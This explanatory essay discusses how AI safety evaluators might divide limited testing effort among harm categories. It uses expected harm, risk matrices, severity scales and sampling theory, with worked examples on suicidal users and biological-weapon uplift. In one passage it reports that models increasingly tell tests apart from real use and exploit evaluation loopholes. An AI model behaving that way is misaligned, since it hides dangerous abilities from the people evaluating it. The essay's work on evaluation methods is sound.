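# Frequency, Severity and the Division of AI Safety Evaluation Effort Among Kinds of Harm

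## The problem of dividing evaluation effort

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can cause a particular kind of harm, or already causes it in use. Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes and independent researchers run other evaluations. These range from a few hundred prepared prompts with a rule for grading the answers to projects that may take a team of specialists months. The same model now writes software, answers medical questions and keeps people company, so the list of harms it could contribute to has no natural end. Evaluation effort, meaning staff time, money and computing, is limited, so somebody has to decide how much of it each kind of harm gets.

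Evaluators often don't record how they decided to divide their effort. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticises current methods for selective testing and for undocumented assumptions about which risks to prioritise. When evaluators do state a rule, a common one is to multiply a harm's frequency by its severity and put the most effort where the product is largest.

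### Testing before release and monitoring after it

A developer can test a model before release or measure its behavior in public use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains both kinds of measurement for one harm, bad replies to users who may be suicidal. For the tests before release, OpenAI chose more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide that were likely to draw a bad reply. Its new GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5 model. OpenAI also estimated that replies short of its standard had become 65% less common in real ChatGPT traffic.

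These two sets of figures measure different things. A 9% failure rate on conversations chosen for their difficulty does not mean that 9% of suicidal users receive a bad reply, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard tests do not represent average traffic. The tests are deliberately difficult because a test that every model passes would not show developers what to improve.

The European Union's AI Act calls the monitoring of AI systems after release a "post-market monitoring system". In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, this covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its AI systems, so that it can see when they need immediate correction. Monitoring has the advantage of covering real users, but when a harm is rare, most of the cases flagged can be false alarms. OpenAI compares this problem to screening for a rare disease. If one person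 in 10,000 has the disease and a test is right 99% of the time, then among a million people the test will find 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it will also flag about 10,000 who are healthy. An automatic search for suicidal conversations has the same problem, and small changes in the counting method can change the published figures considerably.

Monitoring can only record what has already happened, so for a harm that has never occurred, evaluators must rely mainly on testing before release. Such testing has become less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability until after release. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the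 OECD's AI policy site, adds that test conditions can differ materially from those in which people use the model.

### Harm categories

Evaluators test for specific harm categories rather than for harm in general. A harm category is a kind of harm that they treat as a unit, with its own definition, prompts and standard for a bad result. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but these headings are too broad to test against. Evaluators use narrower categories, such as help with cyberattacks and help with biological weapons.

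Evaluators choose how to divide harms into categories, and their choice affects which harms they test for regularly. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. People had presumably suffered from the added problems before then, but OpenAI had not routinely tested for them. Categories can overlap, since one user can show signs of suicidal intent and emotional reliance in the same week. Work on one category can also benefit another. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that its methods for recognising danger that builds up over a conversation, which so far cover self-harm and harm to others, might later help with biology or cyber safety.

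Two categories show how much the reasons for spending evaluation effort can differ. One is bad replies to people in distress. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, which would mean some 1.35 million such people a week if the share stayed the same. Most of them may well get an acceptable reply, but it is hard to say how many do not, because OpenAI reported the reduction in bad replies in real traffic without the starting rate. Still, with this many conversations, even a very low failure rate means bad replies every day. Safeguards around the model can also fail, as described in a report that Chakarian covered for the Los Angeles Times in October 2026 (*ChatGPT's teen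 suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

The other category is help with biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. Those tests measure only what a model can do. An attack also requires somebody who wants to carry one out, gets the materials and succeeds, and that may never happen. An evaluator may therefore spend years on an event that never takes place, and will not be able to tell afterwards whether the effort prevented it.

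### Frequency, severity and expected harm

The frequency of a harm is how often the harmful event occurs in a given period. For a common harm, this is a count, such as the number of bad replies per week. For an event that may never occur, it is the probability that the event happens in that period, such as one chance in 10,000 per year. Such an event could still happen next year, since the figure does not mean that 10,000 years must pass first.

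Severity is how bad one such event is, measured in a stated unit such as deaths, injuries or money lost. Any comparison has to use the same unit on both sides. Thresholds of severity also vary widely. Under the AI Act, one death or serious harm to one person's health is enough for a "serious incident", whereas people who work on extreme risks may reserve "catastrophic" for harms that kill at least thousands.

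Expected harm is frequency multiplied by average severity. If the harm can come about in several ways, one multiplies for each of them and adds the results:

expected harm = (frequency₁ × severity₁) + (frequency₂ × severity₂) + …

The result is an average over many periods. For an event that occurs seldom or never, no actual year need look anything like it.

### Where the product came from

People multiplied the probability of a harm by its severity long before they tested AI models. On 1 February 1953, a storm flood broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a committee to prevent a repetition, which sought advice from several institutions, including the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam. Engineers had once built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*,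 Van Dantzig (1956) instead recognized that no practicable dike is certain to hold. The probability that the sea will rise above a height h in a given year falls as h grows, roughly as p(h) = c·e^(−ah), where c and a are constants that statisticians estimate from tide records. If the dikes have height H and the goods behind them are worth V, the expected loss per year is p(H) × V. Van Dantzig then looked for the height that minimized the sum of building costs and expected future losses.

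On the least favourable values he considered realistic, the sea had a 0.38% chance each year of exceeding the existing 4.25-metre dikes, which protected goods worth 10 billion guilders. The expected loss was 38 million guilders a year, and raising the dikes by one metre would divide it by about 13. After allowing for interest, economic growth and the slow sinking of the land, he arrived at a height of roughly six metres. Because human lives were hard to express in guilders, he proposed multiplying V by a factor to account for the deaths and disorder a flood causes. He held that the responsible authorities, rather than scientists, had to choose this factor.

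American nuclear regulators had an estimate of how severe a reactor accident could be before they had a credible estimate of how often one would happen. As the American Nuclear Society recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 government study found that an accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts for the frequency, which they put at about one in a million per reactor per year, and it conceded that nobody knew the true figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over part of the commission's work, published a fuller analysis in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined risk as the frequency of an event times the magnitude of its consequences, and illustrated the definition with cars. The United States had about 15 million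 car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 was fatal, which makes about 50,000 deaths a year.

For cars, the team could take both numbers from records of past accidents. No American commercial reactor had yet released significant radioactivity in an accident, so for reactors the team broke each imaginable accident down into a series of smaller failures, of pumps, valves and operators, and combined their probabilities. Unlike Van Dantzig, Rasmussen's team declined to convert every harm into one unit, on the ground that people do not agree on the value of a life. It counted early deaths, early illnesses, later health effects and property damage separately. The method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and NRC staff still use it, together with engineering judgement, in regulating power plants.

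The idea has entered AI law in a looser form. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines risk as the "combination" of the probability that a harm occurs and its severity. This definition allows multiplying the two, or sorting each into broad bands and reading the result off a table, without favouring either method. Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapt the nuclear engineers' method to AI, recommend bands as coarse as a factor of ten where no historical data exist.

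### Opposite rankings

AI models give bad replies to people in distress far more often than they help someone build a biological weapon. Help with a weapon is the more severe harm, because one attack could kill thousands of people while one bad reply endangers one person. A natural way to rank the two is to multiply frequency by severity, which works if the evaluator knows both numbers and only their product matters.

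The ranking of two categories of harm can depend on a probability that is hard to estimate. In an invented example, bad replies lead to 50 deaths a year, and a biological attack carried out with a model's help would kill 10,000 people. The two categories have equal expected harm if the probability of an attack is one in 200 per year. At one in 50, the attack accounts for 200 expected deaths a year, and at one in 5,000 it accounts for two. An evaluator who cannot tell one chance in 50 from one in 5,000 therefore cannot say which category ranks higher. Rasmussen's team had the same difficulty with sabotage, which is a deliberate act, as a biological attack is. The team left sabotage largely out of its calculations because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability of a deliberate attack on a reactor.

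Factors other than frequency multiplied by severity probably matter too. NRC's study compares an accident that kills one person every year with an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. Both average one death a year, but the study notes that society generally views the single large event less favourably. People disagree about whether that attitude is a mistake or a sign that multiplying frequency by severity is a flawed measure. Some developers avoid the multiplication by setting a severity threshold and leaving every category of harm below it out of their safety frameworks.

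People who favor spending more evaluation effort on rare catastrophes than their frequency suggests give five reasons. First, a very unlikely catastrophe can still have a larger expected harm than a common harm if it is severe enough. Second, severity may be heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total harm, so the record of ordinary years is a poor guide to that total. Third, some harm is irreversible. Fourth, counterfactual uplift, the harm that occurs with the model minus the harm that would have occurred without it, may be greater for some catastrophes than for harms that are already common. Fifth, developers can measure common harms in use after release, but for a catastrophe they may have only the tests they ran beforehand. An objection from AI ethics is that everyday harms, each far below any catastrophic threshold, add up across very many people to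 a large total, which those who divide the effort neglect.

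## Expected harm as a ranking of harm categories

An evaluator who ranks harm categories by expected harm has to estimate the frequency of each one. For harms that arise in conversations with a chatbot, frequency breaks down into three factors, so the full calculation has four:

expected harm per year = conversations per year × share that raise the category × share of these that the model handles badly × severity per failure

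The developer's usage records supply the first two factors, and safety evaluations supply the third. The fourth usually has to come from outside AI research, for example from medicine.

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 billion conversations a year. One in 1,000 is with a person in distress, and the model handles 10% of these badly, which makes 1,000,000 bad replies. If one bad reply in 1,000 leads to a death, the average severity is 0.001 deaths and the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. In the same year, 1,000 conversations seek help with a biological weapon, and the model gives real help in 100 of them. Each of these failures has a one in a million chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000,000 people. The chance of an attack is therefore 1 in 10,000 per year, and the expected harm is 100 deaths a year.

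A failure in the rare category is on average 1,000 times as severe as one in the common category, but common failures are 10,000 times as numerous. The common category's expected harm is therefore ten times as high. An error in any one factor changes the result by the same proportion, so if the yearly chance of an attack were really 1 in 1,000, ten times the estimate, the two categories would tie.

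### From failure rates to expected harm

Most published safety tests supply only one of the four factors. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In 166 of them, or 79%, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, so an insult and a working recipe for a bomb can each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

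Yu and colleagues show how much changes when evaluators add the second factor. They took the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused harmful requests on a benchmark called AIR 2024. They then multiplied the share of requests it did not refuse by how common each kind of request is in WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries:

failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

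Two of the four results in the paper's main text do not follow from this formula. With the refusal rates printed there, the formula gives about 0.0015 failures per query for violence and about 0.009 for sexual content, but the paper gives 0.0115 and 0.0012. The results differ because the main text swaps both the refusal rates and the results of these two categories, as the paper's appendix shows. The following table uses the appendix's refusal rates.

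| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model's failure rate is about nine times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but sexual content accounts for about 1,000 times as many failures per million queries. These figures rank the categories only by frequency, because they leave out severity. The two categories would have equal expected harm if a self-harm failure were about 1,000 times as severe as a sexual-content failure, which is quite possible, since an erotic story may harm nobody. Refusals are also a doubtful measure for self-harm, because a bare refusal can be a bad reply to someone in crisis. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is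 a biased sample and offer the figures to illustrate orders of magnitude.

Yu and colleagues include severity in a second calculation, on copyright, where courts award damages for violations. They assume a platform gets 3.65 million queries a year, 1% of which are attempts to get protected text past the model's safeguards. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, fails on 0.6% of these attempts, and about 0.2% of the resulting violations end in a lawsuit. That makes 0.44 lawsuits a year, and at $31,591 per award, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

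The choice of $31,591 affects the result more than the rounding does. That figure is the average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award. Expected harm requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards can raise considerably. If the logarithms of the awards are normally distributed with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and the expected cost is close to $180,000.

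Yu and colleagues also apply the method to teenagers in the United States who ask chatbots for mental health advice. They multiply the estimated number who have done so, 5.4 million, by an assumed number of conversations per month, each chatbot's share of users and the share of teenagers who report a given problem in a survey. They conclude that 4.2% of ChatGPT conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent, or about 100,000 a month, receive a reply with too little empathy or understanding. These figures imply about 2.4 million such conversations a month, or three for every four teenagers counted as ChatGPT users. That total depends on the assumed number of conversations, because Yu and colleagues did not have actual counts.

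For suicide attempts that caused an injury, Yu and colleagues also weight the shortcomings of each reply by severity. The resulting burden is about 14 times as large for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both models replied inadequately in 12.5% of cases, because the calculation gives ChatGPT about 20 times as many users as Claude. Per conversation, the OpenAI model's burden is about 30% lower. The paper puts the burden of Google's Gemini at seven times that of Claude, but this figure fits a 23% share of users rather than the 10% that the paper lists. At 10%, it would be about three times. Yu and colleagues caution that the burden measures possible exposure and does not count people who came to harm.

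### Kaplan and Garrick's objection

Some risk analysts would object to the product even if they knew every factor. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) say it is misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because this equates an improbable event that does great damage with a probable one that does little. They call these "clearly not the same thing at all" and prefer to define risk as probability *and* consequence.

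Kaplan and Garrick define risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely that is and what the consequences would be. Each scenario has a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the complete list of these triplets. To draw the risk as a curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The curve then shows the probability of at least 10 deaths, at least 1,000 deaths and so on. The *Reactor Safety Study* contained curves of this kind. Expected harm is the mean of the distribution that the curve describes, and Kaplan and Garrick hold that a single number is not enough to convey a risk.

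The mean leaves out how deaths are distributed across years, as the invented example shows. If the million bad replies are independent of one another, the common category causes between 900 and 1,100 deaths in almost every year. The rare category causes none in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and a million in the remaining one. The probability of at least 500 deaths in a year is close to 100% for the common category and 0.01% for the rare one. For at least 10,000 deaths, it is practically zero for the common category and still 0.01% for the rare one. A health ministry that wants to reduce yearly deaths would put the common category first, and an agency whose task is to prevent mass-casualty attacks would put the rare one first.

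This also limits the curve's use for dividing evaluation effort, because when two curves cross, as these do, they do not settle which category should come first. Somebody still has to decide how much one large event matters compared with many small ones that add up to the same total. One way is to multiply frequency by severity, which counts a death the same whether it occurs alone or with a million others. Kaplan and Garrick make a strong case against reporting only the product, but they do not supply another rule for choosing.

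*Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2* (Mamuji and Etkin, 2019), a survey of how governments rank disasters, gives an example that seems to count against ranking risks by frequency times severity. A community faces two risks. One costs it 1% of its assets every year, and the other has a 1% chance each year of costing it everything. The average annual loss is the same, but the community can live with the first risk indefinitely and may never recover from the second. Mamuji and Etkin call treating the two as equal a "false equivalence".

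A defender of the product can answer that the example measures severity badly. If the end of a community is worse than the loss of all its property, it is more than 100 times as severe as losing 1% of the assets, and the product ranks it higher. This answer works, but it relies heavily on the severity figure, which now has to include everything that makes one large loss worse than many small ones.

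Kaplan and Garrick also argue for drawing a family of curves instead of one, because analysts are unsure of the probabilities themselves. In the invented example, if the yearly chance of an attack could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is between 10 and 1,000 deaths a year. This assumes that such a probability can be estimated at all. They also add an entry to the list for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and the analyst has to give that entry a probability too.

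### Risk matrices

Many organizations sort frequency and severity into levels, often from 1 to 5, rather than estimating them as numbers. They then read the priority of a harm off a grid called a risk matrix. The levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks them without stating how much worse one level is than the next. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reviews the faults that researchers have found in such grids and argues for numerical ranges instead.

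Much of this criticism goes back to the risk analyst Anthony Cox, who found that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking if the more severe harms are less probable, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. Suppose an evaluator scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and calls anything above 0.5 high. A harm with two low scores gets low priority, and a harm with one high score gets medium priority. A harm with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 then gets low priority, although its expected harm of 0.14 is four times that of a medium-priority harm with probability 0.7 and severity 0.05, which is 0.035. Among all harms whose two scores add up to 0.75, every medium-priority harm has a smaller expected harm than every low-priority one, so a random ranking of these harms would be better than the matrix's.

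Eight to Late notes that mixtures of frequent small harms and rare large ones are common. AI harm categories fit this pattern, with bad replies to people in distress at the frequent end and help with biological weapons at the rare end.

The emergency plans that Mamuji and Etkin surveyed contain further examples. Planners in Ohio ranked hazards from 1 to 5, but an event with little or no probability in the next 100 years could rank no higher than 2, however severe. A nuclear accident that destroyed the state would therefore rank below coastal flooding. In Kansas, the lowest probability level covered any yearly chance up to 10%. An attack that kills a million people would get the same probability score whether its yearly chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, although expected deaths would be 100,000 a year in the first case and 100 in the second.

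Mamuji and Etkin also found that at least 18 US states add the scores for probability and severity instead of multiplying them. They call this an error of logic, because an event that happens all the time and harms nobody would still get a substantial score. They are right about scales with equal steps that start at zero. But adding is correct on a logarithmic scale, where each level stands for ten times the one below, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities themselves. For example, a harm with frequency 1 and severity 5 has the same expected harm as one with frequency 3 and severity 3, since both pairs add up to 6. Multiplying the levels gives 5 and 9, so a planner who does this will wrongly rank middling harms above rare catastrophes and very common small harms with the same expected harm.

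### Severity scales for AI harms

The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks uses levels as well. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten types of harm, two of which appear here:

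| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

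If no mitigations are added, the experts' average severity ratings for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and for false or misleading information are nearly equal, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5. The probabilities they gave for reaching the catastrophic level differ much more, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly (16.9% to 26.4% and 8.9% to 18.1%).

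The averages are so close because averaging treats the step from level 3 to level 4 as equal to the step from level 4 to level 5, even though level 4 alone spans about four orders of magnitude in deaths. A risk that is certain to cause between 1 and 99 deaths scores 3. A risk with a 50% chance of doing almost nothing and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people also scores 3, although its expected harm is over 500,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues largely avoid this problem by publishing the whole distribution for each risk, which is in effect a coarse version of Kaplan and Garrick's curve.

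The levels also have to be comparable across types of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains on its website that experts had to use the highest level that applied to any type. An expert could therefore call false information catastrophic because it might destroy public trust, and dangerous capabilities catastrophic because they might kill more than a million people. The thresholds also imply trade-offs between lives and money that few people would defend. Level 3 starts at one casualty or a loss of $1 million, while level 5 starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Some critics doubt that such different harms belong on one scale.

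Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, defend ordinal scales, arguing that exact severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. They point out that curators of a public AI incident database have given the same incident different ratings. Their method needs only the order of the severity levels. It applies a relative of the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, to recorded incidents and ranks political and physical harms as the most urgent. The ranking remained stable when they changed the order of severity or added errors to the ratings. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and the order of the levels alone cannot show whether one severe harm outweighs a thousand mild ones. The method also needs recorded incidents, which do not exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

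*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical benchmark that gives each level of harm a numerical weight. It tested AI systems on 100 cases adapted from physicians' real requests for specialist advice, along with 1,000 variants of these cases. Physicians rated how much harm a patient could suffer if a doctor took a wrong action or left out a necessary one. The scoring counts a moderate harm as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as 24 mild ones.

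To set these weights, Wu and colleagues tried many combinations, checked whether small changes would reorder the AI systems, and chose the lowest weights at which the order was stable enough. This is a sensible way to compare systems on the same cases, because a result that depended on the exact weights would be of little use. However, they did not base the weights on evidence about patients.

This is not evidence that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones, and a ranking of harm categories depends on that ratio. If one category has 100,000 mild failures and another has 5,000 severe ones, the second ranks higher when a severe failure counts as 24 mild ones and lower when it counts as 15. In the invented example, a failure in the rare category is 1,000 times as severe as one in the common category, and the common category has ten times the expected harm. Replacing the ratio of 1,000 with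 24 would make the common category's expected harm appear more than 400 times as large as the rare category's.

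## From expected harm to evaluation effort

The category with the most expected harm does not necessarily warrant the most evaluation effort, even if the evaluator trusts the estimates for every category. Testing may barely reduce a large harm, or the first few tests may remove most of it. The allocation should depend on the marginal return, which is the harm that the next unit of evaluation effort averts. Tests avert harm only indirectly, when their results lead someone to repair the model, add a safeguard or hold back a release.

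### Equal returns on the last unit

If one more unit of effort would avert 60 deaths from bad replies to people in distress but only 40 from biological weapons, the evaluator should shift effort towards the bad replies. Later units usually avert less than earlier ones, so each shift brings the two returns closer together. The split is right when the last unit of effort averts equal harm in every category. If H is a category's expected harm and s(e) is the share of it that e units of effort avert, the condition is

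H₁ × s₁′(e₁) = H₂ × s₂′(e₂) = …

Here s′ is the slope of s, the extra share of harm averted per unit of additional effort. A category gets no effort if the first unit would avert less harm there than the last unit averts in the categories that do get effort.

In the invented example, the common category causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and the rare one 100. Suppose that ten units of effort are available and that each category responds according to

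s(e) = 1 − exp(−ke)

where k sets how fast effort pays off. With k = 1, the first unit averts 63% of a category's harm, and with k = 0.1 it averts just under 10%. If k is 0.1 for the common category and 1 for the rare one, the marginal returns are 100·exp(−0.1e) and 100·exp(−e) deaths per unit. They are equal when the common category gets ten times as much effort as the rare one, which means about 9.1 units against 0.9. This split averts 657 deaths a year. Putting all ten units into the common category would avert 632, and putting five into each would avert 493.

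The split happens to have the same ten-to-one ratio as the expected harms, but this is a coincidence of the chosen values of k. Other values give quite different splits:

| k, common | k, rare | Units for common | Units for rare | Deaths averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 657 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 632 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 164 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 1,073 |
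| 0.0001 | 1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 100 |

In the fourth row, the rare category gets seven of the ten units although it accounts for only a tenth of the expected harm, because three units are enough to avert all but two or three of the common category's 1,000 deaths. In the last row, the rare category gets almost as many units because testing hardly reduces the common category's harm.

The condition depends on falling returns, but some tests avert no harm until the evaluator has paid a large fixed cost, such as hiring biologists. If the rare category in the first row needed two units of preparation before any testing could start, it would be best to give all ten units to the common category. Tests also differ in price. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator would have to buy information about unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000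 each, to test responsibly whether models can exploit them.

There is some evidence that returns do fall. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a tool that stops a test once further runs would add little precision. In trials on public benchmarks, described in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. The tool collects more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for. But precision is not the same as harm averted, and k is much harder to measure. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI system that conducts job interviews for five months. They could not tell how much the firm's evaluations had improved the system, because the firm had left no part of it unevaluated for comparison. For now, an evaluator who uses the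 condition has to guess k.

### Testing to estimate harm

Software engineers faced a related choice long before language models. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes testing to estimate how reliable a program is from testing to find defects so that programmers can remove them. To estimate reliability, testers draw inputs at random from the program's operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in real use.

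Random draws work badly for rare categories. Among 1,000 random conversations with the invented chatbot, about one would be with a person in distress, and the chance that any included a request for help with a biological weapon would be 1 in 10,000. An evaluator can instead test each category separately and weight the results by usage, a method called stratified sampling.

The best number of tests for each category follows from the same reasoning as the allocation condition. Let p be the category's share of conversations, c the average cost of a failure and f the failure rate. The category then adds p × c × f to the expected harm per conversation. If the evaluator estimates f from n tests, the variance of this part of the total is

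(p × c × σ)² / n, with σ = √(f(1 − f))

where σ is the spread of a single pass-or-fail result. One more test lowers the variance by about (p × c × σ)² / n². Setting this reduction equal across categories makes n proportional to p × c × σ, so tests should go where usage × cost × spread is largest.

In the invented example, the model fails 10% of the time in both categories, so the spread of test results is the same. Usage is 10,000 times as high in the common category, while a failure in the rare one does 1,000 times as much harm. Out of 1,000 tests, the common category should get about 909 and the rare one 91. This allocation assumes that the harm per failure is known. If the main uncertainty is whether one failure in a thousand or one in a million leads to an attack, testing more prompts will not reduce it.

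Frankl and colleagues leave the severity of failures out of their analysis. *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation* (Gutjahr, 1995) had already included it by measuring unreliability as the expected cost of failures in real use. Gutjahr used importance sampling, in which testers draw inputs from a distribution other than the operational profile and weight each result to correct for the difference. He determined which distribution gives an unbiased estimate of the expected cost with the least variance.

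When all failures cost the same, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives the best distribution for importance sampling as usage × √f. Adding a cost per failure to the same derivation gives usage × cost × √f. When failures are rare, 1 − f is close to one, so this nearly matches the result for stratified sampling. The two methods differ most for a category in which the model always fails. Stratified sampling needs hardly any tests there because the results don't vary, but importance sampling still draws many because the number of tests that fall in the category varies by chance.

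Evaluators of AI systems use these methods too. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models mainly on inputs likely to cause failures, then corrects the resulting error rate with importance weights. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reweights test results by how often each class of situation occurs in use. OpenAI's 9% failure rate on difficult conversations would need a similar correction.

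All these formulas require an estimate of the failure rate before testing starts. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) avoids this by giving each class of input an estimated failure probability of 1/(2 + t) after t tests. This is the standard estimate if the program has passed all t tests and every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. The method weights the estimates by usage and chooses the tests that minimize their sum, which makes 2 + t proportional to the square root of usage. If the estimates are also weighted by severity, 2 + t becomes proportional to the square root of usage × severity. The rare category in the invented example would then get about 239 of 1,000 tests instead of 91, because the method starts every category at a failure probability of 1/2 and lowers it only as tests pass.

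### Testing to find failures

An evaluator who wants to avert harm has less need for a precise estimate of total harm. If a model fails every time in some category, a few tests are enough to establish the failure rate, but fixing those failures may be the most valuable work available.

Frankl and colleagues compare random tests with targeted ones for a program that has a single defect. A random input from real use exposes the defect with probability q, and a targeted test exposes it with probability d. For small probabilities, targeted testing gives the more reliable program if

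d × number of targeted tests > q × number of random tests

where both numbers are what the same budget would buy. In the invented example, a targeted test exposes a failure 10% of the time in either category. A random conversation contains a bad reply to a person in distress once in 10,000 times, and real help with a biological weapon once in 100 million times. If each category's failures all have one cause, a targeted test is worth running even if it costs up to 1,000 times as much as a random one in the common category, and up to 10 million times as much in the rare one.

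Targeted testing can also waste effort. Frankl and colleagues show that the method that finds the most failures may not produce the most reliable program, because many of those failures might rarely occur in use. As a compromise, testers can use early results to choose later tests. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues, in *Adaptive Test Case Allocation, Selection and Generation*, start from the operational profile, then move tests towards the classes of input where usage multiplied by observed failure rate is highest. They also direct tests at parts of the program that earlier tests rarely reached, since any one technique finds less the longer testers use it. In their experiments, this generally beat testing by the operational profile alone. Their rule gives every failure equal weight, so an evaluator of AI harms would also have to multiply by severity.

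Evaluators often have to divide one budget between finding failures and estimating the failure rate. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) scores methods of choosing tests for code-writing models by how many failures they find and how accurately they estimate the failure rate. A US National Academies panel recommended that operational tests of new defence systems put more emphasis on finding serious deficiencies, relative to certifying that a system meets its requirements.

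### Results that could change a decision

Finding a failure prevents no harm unless somebody acts on it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore advises evaluators to specify, before they develop an evaluation, which decisions depend on it. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much expected loss falls when somebody can see the information before choosing.

Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot is about to release a new version. There is a 20% chance that it handles requests for help with biological weapons as badly as the old one, which would mean 100 expected deaths a year. Otherwise it causes none. A filter would remove the danger but also block medical answers that save 30 lives a year. Without a test, the developer should expect 20 deaths a year if it releases the model unfiltered and 30 if it adds the filter, so it leaves the filter out. With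 a test that is always right, the developer adds the filter only in the 20% of cases that need it, and expected deaths fall to 6 a year. The test therefore prevents 14 expected deaths a year. If it detected only 70% of dangerous models, with no false alarms, it would prevent about 10.

The same test would have no value if the filter had no drawbacks, because the developer would add it anyway, or if its drawbacks were worse than the loss of 100 lives, because the developer would never add it. Zhang and Esposito prove more generally that a finding has no value exactly when the best repair is the same whatever the finding is. If a company that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 intends to keep them whatever the next test of the model's abilities shows, it would probably gain more from testing the safeguards.

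A test can also be less useful if few of the problems it finds get repaired. At the firm that Zhang and Esposito studied, evaluators delivered findings about every two weeks, but the firm changed its system only three times in five months. Zhang and Esposito took this to mean that repairs were scarcer than information, although a policy of bundling changes into a few releases could also explain it. Results also become less useful with age. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as its biggest update had happened, though this estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks.

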